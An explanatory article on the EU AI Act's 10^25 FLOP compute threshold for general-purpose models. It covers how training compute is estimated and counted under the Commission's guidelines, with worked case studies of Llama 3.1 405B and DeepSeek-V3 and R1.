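# AI models near the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold and the disputes over how to classify them

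## The 10^25 FLOP threshold and how training compute is counted

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it concerns AI systems in particular uses, such as recruitment or border control, but Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The provider of such a model (roughly, whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name) must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models have further duties because those models may carry systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the models' capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market through their reach or through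 harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

The EU classifies general-purpose models mainly by training compute, the cumulative number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that went into making a model. The law presumes that a model belongs in the stricter tier if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP here means a total count, not a speed.

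*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives four reasons to base a threshold on training compute, even though the concern is what a model can do. Compute correlates with capability. Developers can estimate it before training and know it before release. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing trade secrets. And because compute is expensive, the rule falls on the developers best able to bear the burden. The study also acknowledges that the correlation has weakened. Better algorithms produce more capability from the same compute, and much of recent models' capability comes from work outside the main training run, including data generated by other models and extra computation when answering. The study recommends using a threshold to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models, rather than all models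 above a fixed level of capability.

A proxy like this can be under-inclusive, leaving out models that lawmakers meant to cover, or over-inclusive, covering models they did not mean to include. To correct these errors, the Act allows the Commission to designate models below the threshold and providers to contest the classification of models above it.

### How a model enters the stricter tier

Under Article 51(1)(a), reprinted at ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them if its training compute is "greater than" 10^25 FLOP, unless its provider shows otherwise. The presumption therefore doesn't cover a model at exactly 10^25 FLOP. Article 51(1)(b) separately lets the Commission designate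 a model as carrying systemic risk, whatever its training compute.

Read literally, Article 51(1)(a) also covers a model below the threshold whose abilities match those of the leading models, even without a Commission decision. This has little effect in practice, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), document C(2025) 5045 of 18 July 2025, left the tools for measuring high-impact capabilities to later legislation. Until that legislation exists, on the Commission's reading, a provider must notify only if its own model reaches the compute threshold or if it makes a large enough modification to someone else's model that is already in the systemic-risk tier. A developer whose model matches the leading ones but was trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP therefore has nothing to report. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities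 for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and systemic-risk criteria among the matters put aside.

Designation by the European Commission is therefore the only realistic way for a model below the threshold to be classified as having systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Act's scientific panel, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. In its published answers on general-purpose models, the Commission mentions capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools, and says that the level of autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that underlie AI agents. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The provider may ask for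 a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and must give new and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision.

Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The deadline can fall before training begins. Developers reserve chips and plan data well ahead of a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start and to notify if the estimate reaches 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is lower, they have to keep tracking compute during training. The notice gives the figure in FLOP, to two significant figures, and explains how the provider calculated it. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider.

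When it notifies the Commission, a provider may argue under Article 52(2) that its model exceptionally does not present systemic risks. The provider bears the burden of proof and can submit benchmark results or forecasts of them. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. This standard changes over time, so abilities that would have led the field two years earlier need not count as high-impact. The Commission also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, which favours a model only slightly above it. It does not accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the tier, because a model that needs them still carries the risk. The provider's duties continue until the Commission tells it that the arguments have been accepted.

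The European Commission summarises those duties as evaluating the model (including by adversarial testing), assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. Providers that release their models under an open-source licence also lose their exemptions from documentation requirements. According to the Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Penalties may be slow to come. CADE's *European Commission clarifies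 obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the Commission department in charge, has so far relied on technical talks with companies and plans to use its formal powers where talks fail.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

No meter on a data centre reads out FLOP. Developers and outsiders calculate the figure, and the Commission accepts two approaches.

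The architecture-based estimate counts the operations a model performs during training. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in matrices. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass of training, text runs through the matrices and the model predicts each next token. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2 operations per parameter per token.

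In the backward pass the training program traces the prediction error back through the model. At every layer it needs two results: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that it can adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the layer before. Each result takes a matrix calculation as large as the forward one, at 2 operations per parameter per token, so the backward pass costs 4. With P parameters and D training tokens, the training compute C is therefore

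C ≈ 6 × P × D.

The Commission gives this formula for large "dense" language models, which use every parameter for every token. It leaves out the arithmetic that grows with the length of the input text, which is negligible in a large enough model. D includes repeated tokens, so in one of the Commission's worked examples, a model trained on 61 billion tokens, repeated 164 times, has a D of about 10 trillion. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them P has to be the number of active parameters. The guidelines do not state this explicitly, but it follows from their more general formula, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in a full pass.

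The hardware-based estimate starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U.

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips achieved during the run. U is well below 1 because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

Consider a hypothetical dense model with 150 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. The architecture-based calculation gives a training compute of 6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under the threshold. Suppose the developer used 7,500 chips for 3 million seconds (just under 35 days), and each chip had a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and ran at 40% utilisation. The hardware-based calculation gives the same total, 7,500 × (3 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

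The two estimates agree because the example was constructed that way. An outsider who knew the chips and the dates but guessed 45% utilisation would get 1.01 × 10^25 and put the same model over the threshold. Peak speed can also be misjudged, because chips run faster on less precise numbers. The Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision, so H has to be the peak speed for the number format the developer used.

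An example in the guidelines shows how much the methods' results can differ. "Model H", a language model with 1 billion parameters, used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The architecture formula would give the same answer only if the model had been trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times the largest amount in any of the Commission's other examples. More likely, the chips ran well below half their peak speed, or some of the hours were spent on something other than training passes.

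### What the Commission counts

The formulas estimate the compute used for a given piece of work, but for models near 10^25 FLOP it is often harder to decide which work to include in the total. Recital 111 of the Act mentions pre-training (the large first run on broad data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of activities that enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. The Commission draws a general rule from this in the annex to its guidelines. Providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, particularly any that directly contributed to updating its parameters. The annex then classifies particular cases.

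| Computation | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
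| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed synthetic-data experiments | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

The table's row on synthetic data, text that an AI model writes for use in training, can make a large difference to a model's compute total. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The developer must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10.

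Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model uses it to generate 10 trillion tokens of worked solutions, then trains it on the best 500 billion. Generation requires only forward passes, at 2 operations per parameter per token, so it uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the selected tokens adds 0.45 × 10^24. The total rises from 9 × 10^24 to about 1.2 × 10^25, which puts the model in the stricter tier. If the same data were publicly accessible, the compute used to generate it would not count, and the identical model would total about 9.5 × 10^24, below the threshold. The Commission's reason for the exemption is that public synthetic text may be indistinguishable from other public text. This is a good reason to exempt developers who scrape the web, but the wording also seems to cover developers who publish their own output, for whom the reason is weak.

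The annex only partly addresses how to count compute for distillation, the training of a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student's total excludes the compute that trained the teacher, but the annex does not separately address the forward passes that produce the teacher's outputs. If those outputs are private, they seem equivalent to other private synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them ought to count. However, how much of a teacher's compute belongs in the student's total is disputed, notably for Meta's Llama 4 models.

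The annex does not name reinforcement learning, although the method is central to recent models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training updates the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The general rule clearly covers the parameter updates. The attempts are forward passes that produce private training data, so the rule on synthetic data should cover them too, including failed attempts. Training a separate reward model to do the scoring is exempt, but the annex leaves open whether the compute used to run that model counts.

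It is also only partly settled whether discarded training runs count. Small experiments do not, because they improve the model only through what the developers learn from them. The unclear case is when a large run goes wrong and engineers restart from an earlier saved copy. The abandoned training left nothing in the final parameters, which suggests leaving it out, but the 90 rejected samples count even though they left nothing in the parameters either.

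Providers may use any method to estimate training compute if, in their best judgement, the true value is within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. If a provider reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true value may be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. The whole margin falls below the threshold only for estimates under about 7.7 × 10^24, and above it only for estimates over about 1.43 × 10^25. Between those values, a provider can follow the guidelines and still report a figure on the opposite side of the threshold from the true value. The threshold applies to the best estimate, so a provider whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 must notify even though the true value may be lower.

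### New versions and other companies' modifications

Companies update their models constantly and name the results as they please, so a cumulative count needs a rule on when one model ends and another begins. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, and everything the provider later does to it, or has others do on its behalf, belongs to the same model, both before and after release. The count therefore restarts only with a new large pre-training run, whatever the version number. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could cross the threshold a year later through further training, and the Commission expects its provider to keep monitoring the total during that time. This is slightly at odds with Recital 111, which refers to methods that enhance a model "prior to deployment". A provider whose model crossed the threshold only through later updates could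 cite that wording to argue that they don't count.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. (The Commission generally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose if its training compute is above 10^23 FLOP.) If a company exceeds the threshold when modifying a model with systemic risk, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission. In 2025 the Commission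 thought few modifications would be that large and described the rule as mainly forward-looking.

The one-third rule leaves a gap near the threshold. Suppose another company trains the invented model further with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The earlier training counts, so the modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^25. But the modification used only 22% of the original compute, so under the indicative test the modifier is not a provider. The original developer did not do the extra training, and its own model is still at 9 × 10^24, so neither company has to notify the Commission. The same can happen to any model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25, because a third more compute would put it over the threshold. The Commission could still respond, since the test is only indicative and designation remains available, but it would first have to find out that the modified model had crossed the threshold.

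### The standing of the guidelines

Unlike Article 51, the counting rules in the guidelines do not bind providers or the courts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and a judge could read "cumulative" more broadly or more narrowly than the annex does. However, the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, which will be reason enough for most companies to follow them.

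The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines since. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) described them as a draft awaiting formal adoption after translation. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), offers them in all 24 official EU languages and gives 18 July 2025 as the only publication date. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update of 30 July 2026, dates guidelines on general-purpose models to 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another. A mistake is more likely than a new edition, because the contents it describes match the 2025 text and the July date is the original one with the year changed. The same update lists no change to the 10^25 threshold in the Digital Omnibus, the amending regulation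 that has applied since 27 July 2026.

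## Llama 3.1 405B: a disclosed figure above the threshold

On 23 July 2024, nine days before the AI Act entered into force, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a dense language model with 405 billion parameters. Anyone could download its weights (the trained parameter values) and run or modify the model on their own machines. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) described it as "the first frontier-level open source AI model". The Llama team's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reported that training used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 50 times as much as the largest Llama 2 model and nearly four times the threshold.

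Few developers working at this scale publish their training compute. In mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the training compute of AI models, listed 33 models that it believed had reached 10^25 FLOP. It rated nine of the entries as high-precision, fourteen as low-precision and ten as speculative. It estimated the compute for OpenAI's GPT-4 from the training hardware, but for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet it had only benchmark scores and a remark by the chief executive about the training cost.

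Meta's disclosure also helped outsiders estimate the compute of other companies' models. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI guesses a model's compute from its benchmark scores, a method called imputation that must be calibrated on models with known compute. To test the method, Epoch imputed Llama 3.1 405B's compute without using Meta's figure and got 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third too low. The average error across all the models in the test was a factor of 2.2. An error of that size would still leave Llama 3.1 405B above the threshold, but it could easily put a model nearer to 10^25 on the wrong side.

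The paper is also relevant to the duty to notify, which can arise before training is complete and so depends on developers being able to forecast their compute. To choose a model size for its budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each and extrapolated from them to a best size of 402 billion parameters. A developer that plans this way knows long before the run ends that it will pass 10^25 FLOP.

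### Checking the figure

Meta reports 15.6 trillion training tokens, so the architecture-based estimate is

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP.

This confirms that Meta's numbers fit together. It is weak evidence that they are true, because Meta may well have used the same formula. The chips offer a more independent check. Meta's model card, reprinted in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million hours on H100 chips for the 405B model. NVIDIA, which makes the H100, gives it a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format in which Meta reports its utilisation. At full speed the chips could have performed

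(30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (9.89 × 10^14) = 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP.

Meta's figure is 35% of that, but the paper reports utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of training and the number of chips.

Part of the gap arises because the formula leaves out the arithmetic for comparing each token with others in the text, which grows with the text's length. In a benchmarking guide for this model, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for one training sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than the 1.99 × 10^16 the formula gives. Meta's utilisation figures seem to include the extra operations. They drop only from 41% to 38% when the sequences become sixteen times longer, and they would have fallen much further if Meta had left out the comparisons. Adding the same 9% to the total gives 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or nearly 38% of what the chips could have done.

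The rest is plausibly lost time. Over one 54-day period the run stopped 466 times, mostly because of faulty hardware, and Meta puts its effective training time at "higher than 90%". If the chip-hours include the stoppages, utilisation during training comes to between 38% and 42%, which agrees with the paper. Some of the hours may also have gone into fine-tuning, since the model card describes them as the total needed to train each model.

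None of this affects the classification. For the true figure to be as low as 10^25, the chips would have had to run at 9% of their peak. Subtracting the 30% margin that the Commission allows from 3.8 × 10^25 still leaves 2.7 × 10^25. The published total is probably too low by the Commission's rules, because it covers only pre-training. Meta then trained the model further in six rounds, typically generating between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt and keeping the best one. The guidelines would count the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating the answers, including the discarded ones, but not for training the reward model that chose the best answers.

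The same shortcut would fail for Llama 3.1 70B. The table applies both methods to all three Llama 3.1 models, assuming 15 trillion training tokens for the two smaller ones. The last column shows the estimate an outsider would get from the chip-hours by assuming 41% utilisation for all three.

| Model | Architecture-based estimate | H100-hours | Implied utilisation | Hardware-based estimate at 41% |
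|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.46 million | 14% | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7.0 million | 25% | 1.02 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 30.84 million | 35% | 4.5 × 10^25 |

An outsider who estimated the 70B model's training compute from its chip-hours and the 405B model's utilisation would get a figure just above the threshold, but the estimate based on the 70B model's architecture is well below it. Either the smaller runs used their chips less efficiently than the 405B run, or their chip-hours include more work besides pre-training.

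Meta's disclosure also raised the limit for companies that modify the model. Under the Commission's one-third test, a company that modifies the 405B model becomes the provider of the result only if it uses more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to do so. If the original compute were unknown and impossible to estimate, the limit would be a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is almost four times lower.

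### The reaction in 2024

Some commentators argued that the model's place above the threshold showed the threshold was badly chosen. Strange Loop Canon's *LLMs breach a threshold*, a blog post from the week of the release, compared the threshold with the American export controls that once classed Apple's Power Mac G4 as a supercomputer. The post argued that regulators had simply set their limits a little above the largest existing models. It also cited a study in which access to Llama 3 gave people no significant uplift in performance, and asked what had changed now that such a model was public.

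*Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) used Epoch AI's estimates to count eight models from seven developers above the EU's threshold on the day the Act entered into force. They included GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so the post was wrong to call Llama 3.1 405B the first model above the threshold. Meta's model was one of the few whose developer had published its training compute, as the start-up Inflection had also done for Inflection-2.

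The usual reply to the charge that the law flags harmless models is that the law doesn't find them harmful. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, correctly describes the rule in Article 51 as a presumption that triggers compliance duties and that the provider can rebut. If a model turns out to be harmless, its developer has lost only the effort of meeting those duties. A reassuring test result doesn't mean the testing was unnecessary, since nobody knew the result beforehand.

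The reply doesn't address the complaint about where the threshold is set. The blog post quotes a more careful defence by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who was writing about the higher American figure of 10^26. She thought it made no sense as a cutoff for "extremely risky AI models" but worked fairly well for identifying models beyond the current cutting edge. That defence is weaker at 10^25. Eight models had already passed that figure when the Act took effect, so passing it showed that a model was in the leading group, not that it was ahead of that group.

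The Act sets no maximum on training compute, and a provider that meets its duties may offer a model of any size. Calviño (2024), in *The EU AI Act migth prevent Meta from implementing their AI models*, nevertheless wrote that the authorities would have to choose between enforcing the law, harming European competitiveness, and changing it to allow more training compute. The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, criticized Meta for testing too little in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024). Under the group's own proposed legislation, Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have needed advance registration and basic benchmark tests, with full licensing required only near 10^26 FLOP.

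The idea that the AI Act kept Llama out of Europe probably comes partly from another decision Meta made that month. Six days before the release, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images, audio and video as well as text, from customers in the EU. Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". According to Axios, the problem was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, not the AI Act. Meta wanted to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, but in June it had received an order to pause.

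Two details support Axios' account. Meta planned to launch the multimodal models in the United Kingdom, which has a nearly identical privacy law, and complained that EU regulators took much longer than UK regulators to interpret the law. Meta also said that the larger text-only Llama would be available in the EU, and *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* confirms that the Llama 3.1 family was available there. If the compute threshold had been the obstacle, Meta would have held back the 405B model first.

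### The legal position in 2026

The law presumes that Llama 3.1 405B carries systemic risk, but the resulting duties are not yet due. Because Meta put the model on the market before 2 August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply with what EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* calls "the relevant obligations". On a natural reading, these include the duty to notify. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's note on the powers the Commission gained in August 2026, advises providers to determine which of their models the rules already cover and to document their reasons.

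Meta does not appear to have announced that it has notified the Commission about this model or tried to contest its classification. Little can be concluded from this, because Meta has until August 2027 to comply and providers notify the Commission rather than the public.

Releasing the model's weights will not exempt Meta from the duties, because the Act's open-source exemptions do not apply to the stricter tier, as both Bommasani and colleagues and CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, point out. Meta might have struggled to qualify for the exemptions anyway. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades how open such models are, does not recognise the Llama licence as open-source and notes that nothing is known about the training data.

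On 18 July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company would not sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The voluntary Code sets out how providers can meet their duties and is the Commission's preferred route to compliance. Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, quotes Kaplan as saying that the Code creates legal uncertainties for developers and goes far beyond the Act. Refusing to sign is lawful, but *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* notes that companies outside the Code must still obey the law and may find it more expensive to do so, because signatories get simplified compliance and more legal certainty.

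Releasing a model's weights openly also makes some of the rules hard to apply. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Commission's new powers include asking a provider, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The official download page for Llama 3.1 405B was still up in August 2026 on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. Meta could take it down but could not retrieve the copies that others have made. CEPS makes the same point about the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose weights spread as ordinary files whatever the law requires of the company. The stricter tier also requires providers to protect a model's weights against theft, which has little effect when the weights are already public.

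### An ageing model above a fixed threshold

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model can cease to have them as others improve, even though its training compute never falls. Llama 3.1 405B plausibly had such capabilities in July 2024. Meta compared it with rival models on well-known tests including MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects; GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions; MATH, which uses competition problems; and HumanEval, which consists of short programming tasks.

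| Test (score in %) | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 (January 2024) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 66.4 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| GPQA | 46.7 | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| MATH | 68.0 | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| HumanEval | 80.5 | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |

The 405B model beat GPT-4 on all four tests. It came close to the two leading models and beat one of them in mathematics. These are Meta's own results, but the company had little reason to overstate its competitors' scores, and Strange Loop Canon reported that users found the model comparable to both leaders.

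That position did not last. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024 with about a third of the threshold's compute, scored higher on most of the same kinds of test. VIPS, a teaching site, recommends the later and smaller Llama 3.3 70B over the 405B for almost every practical use in 2026, because improved post-training closed the gap between them. That gap had been between 4 and 9 points, as the table shows. A recommendation to developers is weaker evidence than a test, and VIPS still prefers the 405B where the last few points of quality matter. But if a model with 70 billion parameters is a reasonable substitute, it is hard to argue that the 405B matches the most advanced models of 2026.

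Meta therefore has a good argument for leaving the stricter tier. The Commission compares a model with others available at the time of notification, so a 2027 notification would have it compare a 2024 model with the best models of 2027. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, which weakens Meta's case because Llama 3.1 405B exceeds it almost fourfold. That factor should count for less as a model ages, because compute is a proxy for capability, which can be measured directly by then.

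The Act reserves the systemic-risk tier for risks specific to the most advanced models. If far more capable models are just as easy to obtain, supervising Llama 3.1 405B prevents little, even though the model is no safer than it was in 2024. People can still do whatever they could do with it then, perhaps with better tools around it.

The same will happen to every model above a fixed threshold, and the category will fill up with old models unless their providers contest the classification or the Commission raises the threshold. Epoch AI counted 8 models above it in August 2024 and 33 about a year later, although not all of them are necessarily on the EU market. The study for the Joint Research Centre had called for a threshold that picks out ten to twenty. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission may update the threshold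 so that the category keeps singling out the most advanced models. Raising it to 10^26 FLOP would immediately remove Llama 3.1 405B from the category, but while it stays at 10^25, Meta has to contest the classification itself to get the model removed.

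## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: frontier-level results at a third of the threshold

In December 2024 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released DeepSeek-V3, a language model whose weights anyone could download. A month later it released R1, which it made by training V3 with reinforcement learning. R1 reasons at length before it answers. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* put V3 on a par with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and R1 on a par with its reasoning model o1, at a small fraction of the price. On 27 January 2025 the chipmaker NVIDIA lost $589 billion in market value.

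DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold and less than a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. V3 still outperformed Llama on almost every test that DeepSeek ran on both models. The AI Act's presumption of systemic risk, which is based on training compute, applies to Llama but not to V3.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek had reason to use compute sparingly because American export controls kept the most advanced chips out of China. Bômont and Rühlig (2025), analysts at the EU Institute for Security Studies, recall that the controls led many people to doubt that China could develop a frontier model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of NVIDIA's H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Of its three well-known techniques, only the mixture-of-experts design lowers the FLOP count.

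According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Of its 61 layers, 58 each contain 257 small sub-networks called experts. One expert in each of these layers processes every token. The model scores the other 256 using the token's current representation and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The remaining 248 are not used for that token, so they add no computation in the forward or backward pass. At 6 operations per active parameter, training takes about 222 billion FLOP per token. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would take about 4 trillion FLOP per token and reach the threshold after only 2.5 trillion tokens.

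The company also ran most of V3's matrix multiplications on 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers. A chip can in theory perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so training takes less time and might cost half as much. But the number of operations is the same, and the Commission counts each one equally whatever its precision, so switching to 8 bits doesn't move a model any further below the threshold.

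Multi-token prediction slightly raises the training FLOP count. V3 predicted the next token, and an extra module predicted the one after that, which gave the model more to learn from the same text. The module adds one layer and repeats the final step that turns the model's internal state into a probability for each possible token. Based on the layer sizes DeepSeek published, this adds about 4% more operations per token. In a trial on a smaller model, the technique raised the score on the programming test HumanEval from 44.5 to 53.7 but left some other scores unchanged or slightly lower. A developer could use such a gain to train on fewer tokens, which would lower the FLOP count. After training, the module can draft tokens ahead of the main model. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, reports that this makes generation 1.8 times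 as fast.

### Counting V3's training compute

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of the two estimation methods because DeepSeek published the inputs for both, and using them carelessly can produce very different estimates.

| Basis | Calculation | Training compute (FLOP) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| Total parameters (wrong) | 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10^25 | Above |
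| Chip-hours at full 16-bit speed | 2.788 million hours × 989 trillion per second | 9.9 × 10^24 | Just below |
| Chip-hours at full 8-bit speed | 2.788 million hours × 1,978 trillion per second | 2.0 × 10^25 | Above |
| Chip-hours at the speed achieved | 2.788 million hours × 385 to 432 trillion per second | 3.9 to 4.3 × 10^24 | Below |

Estimating V3's training compute from its total parameters is an easy mistake, since the 671 billion figure usually appears with the model's name. Doing so overstates the compute eighteenfold and puts V3 above Llama 3.1 405B.

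The two calculations that assume full speed give upper limits rather than estimates. V3's training mostly used 8-bit numbers, so an outsider might estimate its compute from the chips' peak 8-bit speed and the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumed for its "Model H". That would give 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and assuming 51% instead would put V3 over the threshold.

The true utilisation was much lower. Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion operations per second on each chip, or 432 trillion counting comparisons between a token and the tokens after it, which the model ignores. They report these speeds as 39% and 44% of the 16-bit peak, which is equivalent to only 19% and 22% of the 8-bit peak. Applying the published 44% to the 8-bit peak would give 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the right answer.

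Even at the lower speed, the hardware-based estimate of 3.9 × 10^24 is higher than the architecture-based 3.3 × 10^24. Most of the difference comes from the comparisons between tokens, which the short formula omits. Zhao and colleagues include them and put the work per token at 250 billion operations instead of 222 billion, which gives 3.7 × 10^24 for all of pre-training. The rest of the difference, about 1.7 × 10^23, comes from fine-tuning and from extra training that taught V3 to handle longer texts.

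The two estimates are less independent than they seem, because DeepSeek's engineers apparently calculated the speed of 385 trillion operations per second by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the 250 billion operations per token. An error in the operations-per-token figure would therefore affect both estimates. The chip-hours are a better check on the number of tokens. The cluster processed 273 billion tokens a day, so 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, which is close to the 2.664 million DeepSeek reported for pre-training.

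That match is almost too close, because it leaves no time for breakdowns. The reported figure is also exactly 14.8 times the 180,000 hours DeepSeek gives per trillion tokens, so the company may have multiplied a typical rate by the number of tokens instead of adding up logged hours. This hardly matters for the threshold, since idle chips add hours but no FLOP.

Anyone can count V3's parameters from the public weights, but only DeepSeek knows how much text it trained the model on. A model with 37 billion active parameters would need 45 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, so V3 would exceed the threshold only if DeepSeek had understated its training data threefold.

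### What reinforcement learning adds for R1

DeepSeek made R1 from V3-Base, the version of V3 before fine-tuning. During R1's reinforcement learning, a program scored answers to mathematics and coding questions by checking the final result. Under the Commission's view of a model's lifecycle, V3 and R1 arguably count as one model because both come from the same large pre-training run. Their training compute would then be added together.

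DeepSeek disclosed R1's chip-hours in September 2025, when *Nature* published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The article's figures are in a supplement, but the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes a breakdown. DeepSeek used 101,000 H800-hours to train R1-Zero, a first model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, 5,000 to create fine-tuning data and 41,000 to train R1 itself.

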